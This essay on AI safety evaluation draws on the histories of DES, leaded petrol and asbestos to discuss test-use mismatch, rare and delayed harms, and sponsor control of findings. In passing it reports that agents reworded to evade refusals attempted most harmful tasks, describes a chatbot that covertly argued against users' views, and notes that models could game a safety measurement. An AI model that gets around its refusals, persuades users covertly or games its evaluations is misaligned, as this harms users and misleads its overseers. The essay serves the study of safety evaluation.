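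The idea of giving DES during pregnancy came mainly from George and Olive Smith, a gynaecologist and a biochemist at Harvard. They believed that many miscarriages followed a fall in the hormones that maintain a pregnancy, and that DES would stimulate the placenta to make more. Under their schedule, a woman started at 5 milligrams a day in about the seventh week. Her daily dose rose by 5 milligrams every two weeks until the fourteenth week, then by 5 milligrams every week until it reached 125 milligrams in the thirty-fifth.

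The course totals nearly 12 grams. A woman taking 1 milligram a day for menopausal symptoms would take about 0.2 grams over the same 29 weeks, so the total pregnancy dose was almost 60 times as large. The FDA had already approved the drug when it allowed makers to add the pregnancy use in 1947.

Almost nothing learned in 1941 applied to the new patients. They were pregnant, they took a different dose, and their fetuses were also exposed to the drug. Around 1940, Greene, Burrill and Ivy had already reported that giving DES and other oestrogens to pregnant rats altered the sex organs of their young. Reviewing the 1947 application as an addition to an old one made it easier to rely on six years of apparently safe use by other people, whereas a reviewer who treated it as a new drug would have had to ask what DES did to the offspring.

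### Medical advice tested without patients

AI models can also have users and uses that their tests didn't cover. Models do very well on medical exam questions, and many people now ask chatbots about their symptoms. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in February 2026, tested whether the models' knowledge reaches the person asking.

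Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate. The researchers then asked 1,298 British adults to name the relevant conditions and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

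Given the full scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, while people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group.

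In conversations with real people, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of what the model needed. More cases went wrong later, when the model named a relevant condition but the person did not include it in the final answer. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which only about a third were correct, and people were not good at telling which ones.

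Small differences in wording mattered too. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. A model correctly told one of them to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Neither of the tests the researchers tried without human participants would have predicted these results. In some scenarios, a model scored over 80% on related exam questions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the answer right. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores were unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult. This is a concern for the mental health tests that OpenAI and Transluce run, which also rely on simulated users. Simulations can still expose bad replies, but a good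 score in one is weak evidence that real people will do well with the model.

The trial's participants were acting out an illness, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or worse. The data are from August to October 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will close the gap or widen it.

The trial only partly parallels the Ohio inquiry. Both involve the same mismatch between test and use, and the researchers measured its effect. But they did not document a case of a developer clearing one of these models for medical advice because of its exam scores.

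Weidinger and colleagues complain that few evaluations of AI include any human interaction. Cost is only part of the reason. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in total, but collecting the data took eight weeks, which is longer than many outside testers get before a release. A developer could still learn a lot from a smaller trial. With 100 answers, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, much smaller than the 60-point gap in Bean and colleagues' study.

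### Conversations longer than the tests

OpenAI has described a mismatch of its own. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. The same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, but give an answer that broke the company's rules many messages later.

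This directly parallels the two-year limit of the Ohio inquiry. In both cases, safety held up under brief exposure and weakened under the longer exposure of real use. Here the developer itself documented the failure, though that does not establish what caused Adam Raine's death.

Length of use would matter even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose a model handles 99% of risky messages properly and each reply is independent. Someone who sends one such message has a 1% chance of getting a bad reply, but someone who sends 100 over several months has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The average for single replies is therefore a poor measure of how safe the model is for its heaviest users, who are probably also the people most at risk.

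In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its newest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm. This was an improvement in testing as well as in the models, because it gave outsiders a number to track. OpenAI could also publish how the length of its test conversations compares with the longest 1% of real ones, since only OpenAI can measure those.

### Teenagers and companion chatbots

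Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many of them written by other users. It opened to the public in 2022 and accepted users aged 13 and over in most countries. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to one of its characters and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother sued the company that October. In December 2024, more than two years after its launch, Character.AI introduced a separate model for users under 18. In autumn 2025 it announced that it would bar them from open-ended conversations with its characters.

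The Ohio doctors had the partial excuse that children didn't buy petrol, but Character.AI had teenage customers and knew it. A 14-year-old may use a companion chatbot in ways that an adult tester wouldn't, such as treating it as a first romantic partner or hiding it from everyone who might notice a problem. The comparison between the two cases is only partial, because there is no good public record of what the company tested on or for teenagers before launch.

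Testing on the most vulnerable users is also hard, because no ethics committee would let a developer give distressed 14-year-olds an unproven chatbot. Developers can instead ask clinicians who treat teenagers to script and play teenage users, run supervised studies with teenagers on harmless subjects such as homework, and compare how teenagers and adults phrase things. If that leaves too much uncertainty, they can exclude the group until they know more, as drug regulators often do with pregnant women. They would have to check users' ages, because a stated age limit alone doesn't keep teenagers out.

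### Chatbots that become agents

The same model can behave differently when a developer turns it into an agent by giving it tools to take actions, such as clicking through websites or running programs. In 2024 Kumar and colleagues gave a web browser to models that had been trained to refuse harmful requests in chat. As agents, the models often carried out requests they had refused as chatbots. When people reworded the requests to get around the refusals, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, and one built on o1-preview attempted 63.

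This is likely because the refusal training consisted mostly of conversations, which don't look much like a browser full of buttons. DES is the closer comparison here, since it passed review for one use and then went into another without a fresh review. The comparison is only partial, because the researchers built these agents themselves to test the models. Developers now test their models as agents before release, so the 2024 figures are a poor guide to current models. But the problem returns with each new setting. A model that passed its tests with a browser may later get access to someone's email, a memory that lasts for months, or a team of other agents.

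### Control groups that already use AI

The control group in an AI trial may already be getting help from AI, much as the Ohio men already carried lead. To measure how much a model helps with a dangerous task, evaluators can give it to one group and let another use only the internet. But a web search now often puts an AI-written answer above the results. If the control group reads those answers, the trial measures what the new model adds to older ones, and a small difference could mean either that AI gives little help or that both groups got a lot of it.

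A developer who compares a new model only with its predecessor can miss a problem that both share. For example, comparing one Claude version with another on Anthropic's password-guessing test would have shown no change, because they all guessed every time. Evaluators should report the absolute rate as well as the difference. In trials with people, they should record what the control group used and, if possible, include a third group with no AI.

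### Comparing tested use with expected use

An evaluator can write down the conditions of the test beside the conditions of use before looking at any results. The Public Health Service had most of the left-hand side of this comparison in its own files:

| What to compare | Leaded petrol when tested | Leaded petrol in later use | What to ask about an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Working men | Everyone, including infants | Which ages, languages and states of health did the tests leave out? |
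| Duration | About two years | A lifetime | How long are the longest test conversations and the longest real ones? |
| Scale | At most 5% of petrol sold in two cities | About 90% of American petrol | How many people will use it, and how often? |
| Setting | Cars and garages | Streets, homes and playgrounds | Which tools, permissions and memory will it have? |
| Baseline | Men who already carried lead | People who carried more | What AI did the comparison group use? |

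Where the columns differ, the evaluator has to test the missing condition, restrict the product to what the tests covered, or explain why the difference doesn't matter. Evaluators of DES in 1947 had no good explanation. A chatbot that moves from English into French may need only a few extra tests.

The expected use is a forecast, so some of it will be wrong. Developers should therefore decide in advance which changes will lead to a new test:

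- The product becomes available to a younger age group, or usage data show that one is already there.
- The longest 1% of conversations exceed the longest ones tested.
- The model gains a tool, a lasting memory or permission to act without approval.
- People start to rely on it for a purpose the tests left out, such as medical advice.
- The number of users or the hours of use double.

Doubling is an arbitrary threshold for a new inquiry, but it would have worked fairly well for leaded petrol. The fuel's share of sales rose from 5% to 70% or more by 1937, doubling three times along the way. Three further inquiries in about a decade would have been affordable, and each would have had more exposed people to examine than the one before.

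A list like this needs someone who has to act on it. The 1926 committee wanted the Surgeon General to supervise further research, but the money depended on Congress. The committee set no deadline and did not say what would happen to sales if nobody did the work. A developer can put a named person in charge, set aside the money before release, and state that the new use will stay disabled until the results are in.

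## Sizing the test for rare and delayed harm

The best trial of DES in pregnancy came out in 1953, 18 years before doctors learned that the drug caused cancer. *Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value?* (Dieckmann, Davis and colleagues, 1953) reported on 1,646 women, about half of whom took a placebo, and showed that DES did not prevent miscarriage. But the trial had almost no chance of finding the cancer, which was too rare for a trial of that size and took about twenty years to appear.

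### A good trial that changed too little

The trial took place at the Chicago Lying-in Hospital. Women joined between the sixth and twentieth weeks of pregnancy, and staff assigned them alternately to DES or an identical placebo, according to *Long-term cancer risk in women given diethylstilbestrol (DES) during pregnancy* (Titus-Ernstoff, Hatch and colleagues, 2001). *The DES story*, by Ibarreta and Swan, calls the trial randomised. Alternation is weaker than randomisation because anyone who knows the order can influence which group a patient joins, but neither the women nor their doctors knew who was taking DES. The 840 women on DES followed the Smiths' schedule of rising doses, and 806 took the placebo.

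DES did not reduce miscarriages, premature births, deaths around the time of birth or toxaemia, a dangerous complication of late pregnancy. Willard Allen, a doctor from St. Louis, said in the published discussion that his study of 350 patients had given nearly identical results. George Smith admitted that he and his wife wished they had given their own comparison group a placebo.

Defenders of DES still had one reasonable objection to the trial. The Chicago women were healthy, while the Smiths' patients had a history of bleeding or repeated miscarriage (Herbst, 2015, *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment*). Defenders could therefore still argue for DES in high-risk pregnancies, but not for giving it to every pregnant woman. One maker's advertisement nevertheless recommended it for "ALL pregnancies" (UChicago Medicine, 2018, *The DES saga*).

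Use of diethylstilbestrol fell but did not stop. *Diethylstilbestrol in Pregnancy* (Heinonen, 1972) estimated that 10,000 to 16,000 American girls a year were born in the 1960s to mothers who had taken the drug.

*Dangers of diethylstilboestrol* (Brackbill and Berendes, 1978) reexamined the trial's 1953 figures and concluded that DES had significantly increased miscarriages, premature births and deaths of newborns, the outcomes doctors prescribed it to prevent. Brackbill and Berendes already knew that the drug was harmful, which makes harm easier to find in old data, but Ibarreta and Swan note that the methods used in the reanalysis were available in 1953. If the reanalysis is right, the trial was big enough to find an immediate harm, and the original researchers missed it because they were looking for a benefit.

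### The rule of three

No analysis of the 1953 data, however, could have revealed the cancer. The rule of three, a simple statistical formula, shows how large a trial would have had to be to detect it.

Suppose a harm strikes each person independently with probability *p*. The chance that a test of *n* people finds no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

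(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 tests with no cases of harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%. If it were higher, the chance of seeing no cases would have been less than 5%. The 1% figure is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero.

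### What the Chicago trial could have found

The cancer, clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina or cervix, developed in about 1 in 1,000 women whose mothers had taken DES, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*. The 840 women on DES would have had about 420 daughters, ignoring miscarriages and twins. Even if Dieckmann's team had followed every daughter for twenty years, they would have expected only 0.42 cases, and the chance of seeing none would have been 66%.

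*Follow-up study of male and female offspring of DES-treated mothers* reports that by 1977 researchers had examined 229 daughters exposed in the trial and found no cancer. By the rule of three, that result was compatible with any risk up to 1.3%, about 13 times the actual risk.

For a 95% chance of seeing even one case, the team would have needed about 3,000 exposed daughters, and so about 6,000 pregnant women on DES, seven times as many as they had. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) reports only four cases among 4,822 exposed women, compared with an expected 0.15 without DES.

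Waiting for cases to appear among the trial's children would have taken as long as it actually took to discover the harm. The children were born in the early 1950s and the average age at diagnosis was 19, so most of their cases would have been diagnosed around 1971.

But other injuries were extremely common among the same daughters. In the 1977 follow-up, 66.8% of the exposed daughters had adenosis, which is gland tissue in the vagina where it doesn't belong, compared with 3.6% of the daughters whose mothers took the placebo. About 40% of the exposed daughters had unusual ridges in the vagina or cervix, and none of the 136 unexposed daughters did. Examining 20 exposed and 20 unexposed daughters would very probably have shown that something was wrong. The National Cancer Institute estimates that 33% of exposed daughters had fertility problems by age 45, compared with 15% of other women.

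So the trial was large enough to detect most of the harm DES did to daughters, but it had no plan to examine them again as they grew up. Some of the changes DES caused show up only in a special examination, which doctors had no reason to perform on healthy girls until the cancer cases appeared.

### How eight patients were enough

In 1966, doctors in Boston began to see clear-cell cancer in women between 15 and 22. It was rare even in old women, and Arthur Herbst, a gynaecologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, had never heard of it in young ones. He and his colleagues interviewed the patients' mothers. One mother said she had taken a drug called DES during pregnancy and wondered whether it had anything to do with the cancer.

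For each of eight patients, the researchers chose four healthy women of the same age for comparison. In 1971 they reported that seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the other 32 mothers had. (UChicago Medicine says that one of the 32 had, which is a mistake.)

Seven of the 40 women were exposed to DES, and all seven were among the eight patients. There are 18,643,560 possible groups of seven among 40 people, and only eight of those groups consist entirely of patients, one for each patient left out. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance of this result would therefore be 8 in 18,643,560, or about 4 in 10 million. This calculation ignores the matching of patients to comparison women, but no reasonable correction would make the result look like luck. A second study confirmed the link within months.

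Herbst needed a comparison of only 40 people to find a harm that a trial of 1,646 women was too small to detect, because he started from the disease. A trial has to wait for cases to appear among thousands of healthy people, whereas Herbst already had the cases and only had to look for what they had in common. This works best for a signature harm, one so rare without the product that a handful of cases suggest a cause. If DES had instead raised the rate of a common cancer by 1 in 1,000, nobody would have noticed eight extra patients.

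Discovering the dangers of DES also took luck, because the cases were concentrated in Boston. At Heinonen's estimate of 10,000 to 16,000 exposed girls a year, a risk of 1 in 1,000 means only 10 to 16 cases in the United States for each year of births. If these had been spread evenly among hospitals, most doctors would never have seen two. But the Smiths worked in Boston, and women took DES in 1.5% of the pregnancies Heinonen studied at the Boston Lying-In Hospital. Ibarreta and Swan think that without this concentration of cases, the dangers might well have gone unrecognised.

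### Asbestos workers who had not been there long enough

A larger study won't detect delayed harm if it ends before the harm appears. Asbestos usually takes ten years or more to scar the lungs visibly, and mesothelioma typically appears 20 to 50 years after a person first breathes the dust.

In the 1930s the US Public Health Service examined more than 500 workers at asbestos textile factories in North Carolina and measured the dust around them. *A Study of Asbestosis in the Asbestos Textile Industry* (Dreessen et al., 1938) reported very little lung scarring among people who worked in less than five million particles of dust per cubic foot of air, and proposed that level as a tentative limit. That limit remained the usual American guideline for about thirty years.

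Few of these workers had been in the industry for more than ten years, so the survey came decades too early to detect mesothelioma. A worker's good health after four years of exposure is almost no evidence about the risk after twenty, and adding another thousand such workers would not have changed that.

The main survey also missed some of the people most likely to be ill, because the factories had dismissed workers suspected of having asbestosis shortly before it began. Later accounts put the number dismissed at about 150, which would be more than a fifth of the dismissed and surveyed workers combined. If half of them had the disease, the main survey missed about 75 cases. The doctors knew about the dismissals and examined some of these people, but a dust limit based mainly on those still at work was bound to look safer than it was.

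AI developers can miss cases in a similar way when they study only current users. Someone who stops using a chatbot because it fed their delusions, or because they are in hospital, disappears from next month's usage data. A developer could ask a sample of people who close their accounts why they left, as the doctors in Ohio did in 1925 when they traced workers who had quit.

### Ten thousand clean answers

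Suppose an evaluator gives a new model 10,000 test prompts and it handles every one properly. That is a large test by current standards. But people send language models billions of messages a day, and the rule of three shows how much harm the test leaves possible:

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
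| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

Even these limits are optimistic, because the rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the evaluator made 10,000 prompts by filling in 100 templates, and the model responds the same way to every version of a template, there are only 100 independent tests and the limit is 3%.

OpenAI's figures from October 2025 show how rare the most important situations can be. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares represent roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Only 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain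 about one.

These figures estimate how many users were in trouble and don't measure how often ChatGPT answered them badly. They are also uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledged, because detection errors can greatly distort estimates of something rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of healthy users would produce 800,000 false alarms a week, more than the total estimate for psychosis and mania.

Evaluators can test rare situations by selecting them deliberately, as OpenAI does when it builds tests from difficult conversations. Finding no failures in 3,000 conversations that all involve signs of psychosis limits the failure rate in such conversations to 0.1%. Getting the same assurance from random messages would take about 30 million of them. Selecting cases this way is close to what Herbst did, and it has the same weakness, since someone must already know where to look.

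### The same question asked 10,000 times

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and grant it the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the likeliest next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, a more cautious model, the share rose from 1% to 27.1%.

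Few users will ask the same thing 10,000 times, but a popular model may well get similar requests from 10,000 people, some of whom will use wordings that are more likely to get a harmful answer. The researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times, with no wording designed to trick the model being tested. For one request about making a person feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, an increase that testers would have missed if they had only repeated one wording, however many times.

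Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collect those answers, and then calculate how likely the unaltered model would have been to give each one. If the altered model is 100 times as likely to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, an evaluator using ordinary sampling would need 30,000 harmless answers to rule out a rate that high.

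The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have, and uses another AI model to judge which answers are harmful. The experiments covered small models answering single questions. Developers could use the method on their own models now, but nobody has shown how well it works on an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

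Evaluators can also measure how close a model comes to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each test prompt produces a given bad output, even if that output never appears in the test. It then extrapolates from the highest probabilities to estimate how much higher the worst prompt's probability would be in a larger set.

Their forecast rests on a regularity in the highest probabilities. They turn each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. If *S* is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then near the top of the range

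log *S* ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. On that line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same fraction. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the bad output, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The logarithm has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, a model that looked safe in the test will have about a 1 in 460 chance of producing the bad output on the worst of 10,000 prompts, and about a 1 in 60 chance on the worst of 100,000.

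Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Using 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the right answer in 86% of cases, which is good for such a long extrapolation. Across all the sizes they tried, their forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time. But in most of these tests they measured the probability of one particular sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer took too much computing. Angell and colleagues propose their shortcut as a solution to this problem.

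The forecast also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two distributions differ, for example when attackers change their requests in response to the model.

A later test, in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, suggests that the method can fail even when the assumption holds. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real messages to chatbots, all marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They split the messages at random, so the small and large sets came from the same source. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen to illustrate a large error.

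They say this can happen because the highest scores may not follow a straight line, or because the large set may contain a rare kind of prompt that the small set lacks. In the second case, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 100 million defeats a model's safeguards, a test of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion real uses will contain about 100. If a kind of prompt is missing from the test and has nothing in common with the prompts that were tested, no calculation from the test results can reveal it.

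Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make their failures easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60. On the real toxic messages, a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of about 3. A model trained this way could learn to score well on the measurement without becoming safer. They checked for this in one experiment by sampling full replies. The trained model never leaked the password it was supposed to protect, whereas the original leaked it in 388 of 8,064 replies. Their largest trained model had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

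For now, an alarming forecast is a good reason to investigate before release, but a reassuring one should carry little weight. It can't replace having people try to cause new kinds of failure.

The comparison with Dieckmann's trial is partial. Researchers have shown that, for the same statistical reason, ordinary tests of AI models are too small to reveal some harmful answers. But they have not documented a release in which a developer missed a serious harm because its test was too small.

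### Slow effects on the people who use AI

Some effects of AI may build up over months or years, as the effects of asbestos do. A person who relies on a tool may lose the skill it replaces, and the tool will seem entirely beneficial as long as it keeps working.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill among doctors at four clinics in Poland. The clinics had introduced software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

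The drop of six percentage points is probably more than chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a heavier workload or a healthier group of patients could explain part of it. The software was also an image detector rather than a language model. The study's design is still worth copying because it measured doctors with the tool switched off. A conventional evaluation, which compares doctors using the software with doctors working without it, could have reported an improvement and missed the loss of skill.

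Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) had a more reassuring result in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved their opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinions by 21 points.

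This is useful evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly change its users' politics within a couple of months, but weaker evidence about longer periods. If the effect grew at a steady rate, it would reach 6.5 points in a year, though it might just as easily level off or fade. The test was also narrow because it covered only one policy, and people may be harder to move on politics than on, say, how they see a friend or spouse.

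The parallel with DES and asbestos is also only partial for slow harm. Developers release models after weeks of testing and people use them for years, so the tests can't detect harm that appears long after exposure. But the colonoscopy study is an early warning about one tool, and nobody has yet shown that AI chatbots cause delayed injury on anything like the scale of DES or asbestos.

### When the model changes before the study ends

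DES was the same chemical in 1971 as in 1941, so a study that took twenty years still described the drug doctors were prescribing. AI models change much faster. Anthropic released new versions of Fable in June, September and November 2026. At that pace, a version would no longer be the newest soon after an eight-week study of it ended, and a two-year study would outlast about nine versions. The colonoscopy results appeared in 2025, using data from 2021 and 2022.

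Developers can therefore dismiss almost any long study as being about an obsolete model. Sometimes they will be right. Rapid replacement even limits some harms, as when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o after four days. But a person who has talked to chatbots every day for three years has had three years of exposure, even if the models changed. If every version writes the user's essays, replacing one with the next won't restore the user's ability to write.

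Long studies should therefore concentrate on habits and features that persist between versions, such as relying on a chatbot for company or letting it do a skilled task. Researchers would follow the same people over time and record which models they used and how much. They would also need to test how people perform without AI, as the Polish study did, and plan for the shrinking number of people who have never used it.

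Because staff in the Chicago trial had recorded who took DES, researchers could trace the women and their children decades later. In the 1990s, Titus-Ernstoff and colleagues completed the follow-up of 69% of the original patients, using questionnaires and death certificates. They found breast cancer in 63 of the women who had taken DES and 49 of those who had taken the placebo, a difference that could have been due to chance. When they combined these women with a much larger group from other hospitals, the risk was 27% higher with DES, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

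AI developers could prepare for the same kind of work at little cost. They could keep every released model so that researchers can run new tests on it later. They could also ask several thousand volunteers for permission to contact them again in five and ten years. If the companies agreed to ask the same questions, researchers could combine the results, which would make rare harms easier to find.

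Before each release, evaluators should also decide what failure rate would be unacceptable and calculate how many tests they need to rule it out. If a developer would tolerate no more than 100 failures in a billion uses, it needs 30 million representative tests with no failures. If it can't run that many, the system card should state the upper limit on the failure rate that the tests did establish, and how many failures that limit would allow at the expected level of use. For slow harms, the card should state the longest period over which anyone has studied users, even if that is only eight weeks.

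## Keeping the sponsor from controlling the findings

In September 1923 General Motors agreed to pay the US Bureau of Mines to test leaded petrol on animals. They changed the contract twice over the following year. By the end of summer 1924 Ethyl, the company General Motors and its partners had just created to sell the lead additive, could veto anything the Bureau wanted to publish.

A sponsor can control a test's findings by deciding what the test measures, who holds the data, what gets published, or who can make a living in the field. Removing one of these controls can leave the others in place. For example, the right to publish does little to help an evaluator who ran the wrong test or never saw the important records.

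### The veto over the Bureau of Mines

In *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz use unpublished letters to trace how the contract changed. The first version left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions, although General Motors asked it not to issue press or progress reports along the way. In June 1924 the company added a clause that let it see every manuscript for "comment and criticism". Two months later Ethyl asked for "comment, criticism, and approval", and the Bureau agreed.

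Letting a company comment on a draft often improves the report, because the company can correct mistakes, but a right of approval also lets it block publication.

In July 1924, three months before the report came out, General Motors' research director Graham Edgar told the American Medical Association that the study would show no danger of lead poisoning from exhaust, even after prolonged exposure. Meanwhile, Bureau officials were avoiding the word "lead" in their own letters in case one leaked to a newspaper.

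The contract shows that Ethyl could have suppressed an unfavourable finding, but not that the Bureau had one. Critics at the time mostly attacked the tests themselves. According to Kovarik, Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, noted that the Bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up. Others thought that the Bureau had used too few animals for too short a time. In a real garage, dust settles and people stir it up for years. The Bureau's tests could not have shown the effects of that dust, even if it had published every measurement.

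Nobody has shown that General Motors chose those conditions. Yandell Henderson, the Yale physiologist, complained that the investigators had kept using unsuitable conditions despite many protests. He had already refused to study the additive for General Motors because he wanted more freedom than the company offered, and he then declined to join the Bureau's study. Needleman and Gee recount that soon afterwards he lost his long-standing contract with the Bureau and another with Standard Oil.

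Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health advised the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group that opposed leaded petrol, while working as a consultant for Ethyl without the group's knowledge. He secretly passed the group's criticisms of the report to the government so that officials could prepare a reply. He also wrote an editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* declaring that reports from around the country supported "complete safety". The journal printed it unsigned, so readers would have taken it for the view of their profession.

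The Surgeon General's conference of May 1925 resolved that the next investigation should use only public funds, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959). That resolution led to the 1926 committee's study in Ohio. But the public money ended with the study, and for decades afterwards most of what anyone knew about lead in people came from Robert Kehoe.

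### Robert Kehoe's threshold

Kehoe was simultaneously a professor of physiology at the University of Cincinnati, the director of its Kettering Laboratory and the medical director of Ethyl. Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors had started the laboratory with a gift of $130,000. He held that people naturally absorb lead, that the body can cope with it, that it is harmless below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below it.

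To find the threshold, Kehoe had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or years, and looked for the level at which a physical examination would detect an effect. He arrived at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. This method could only find a threshold for visible illness. If a child with 40 micrograms became slower at school but looked healthy, Kehoe would have counted that child as unharmed.

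He also had trouble finding a comparison group without lead. He first used workers at the same plant who did other jobs. When critics objected that these men were exposed too, he went to a remote farming village outside Mexico City and found lead in the villagers' food, utensils and excreta. He concluded that lead was natural everywhere, but the villagers' lead may have come from their utensils, since lead-glazed pots have poisoned people since Roman times.

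Kehoe may have believed all of this sincerely, but nobody outside the industry had comparable data to correct him with. Bridbord and Hanson, two former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) that the industry was the main funder of research on lead's health effects and could require approval before publication. Nearly all the relevant studies published before the early 1970s favoured the industry. Bridbord and Hanson were opponents of the industry, having drafted the first federal rule limiting lead in petrol on health grounds, but nobody disputes that Kehoe held several jobs.

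### The review of 1959

In November 1958 Ethyl asked the Surgeon General for guidance on raising the maximum amount of additive from three to four cubic centimetres per gallon. The Public Health Service still had no power to refuse, but it appointed a committee of five specialists, who met for two days in January 1959. One of them was William Yant, co-author of the Bureau of Mines study that found Freon 12 safe to breathe.

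The industry presented the technical case for the increase and wrote the main memorandum on its health effects. Kehoe attended the first day as Ethyl's medical consultant. On the second day, the committee met privately with government staff.

The committee reported that it could not give a conclusive answer because it lacked medical data, and called it "regrettable" that nobody had carried out the studies recommended in 1926. It noted that some authorities believed people were already close to the limit of the lead they could tolerate. It still concluded that the available data did not point to a significant increase in the danger to the public, and it accepted a gradual rise.

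None of this required anyone to falsify a result or censor a report. The committee pointed out the gap in the evidence, but it had little ground for objecting because it had no independent measurements to compare with the industry's. It did ask for new government studies of lead in city air and in people, to begin immediately.

### Two measurements from outside

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to study lead pollution by accident. While working out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites, he kept finding stray lead in his samples. It came from the air, the water, and even his own hair. He had to develop extremely clean methods to get rid of it, and these also let him measure how much lead was in the environment before industry.

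In 1965 Patterson argued in the *Archives of Environmental Health* that Kehoe had confused typical levels of lead with natural ones. The Mexican farmers were contaminated too, much like the Ohio men who used ordinary petrol. The journal asked Kehoe to review the paper. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publication so that other scientists could demolish the argument.

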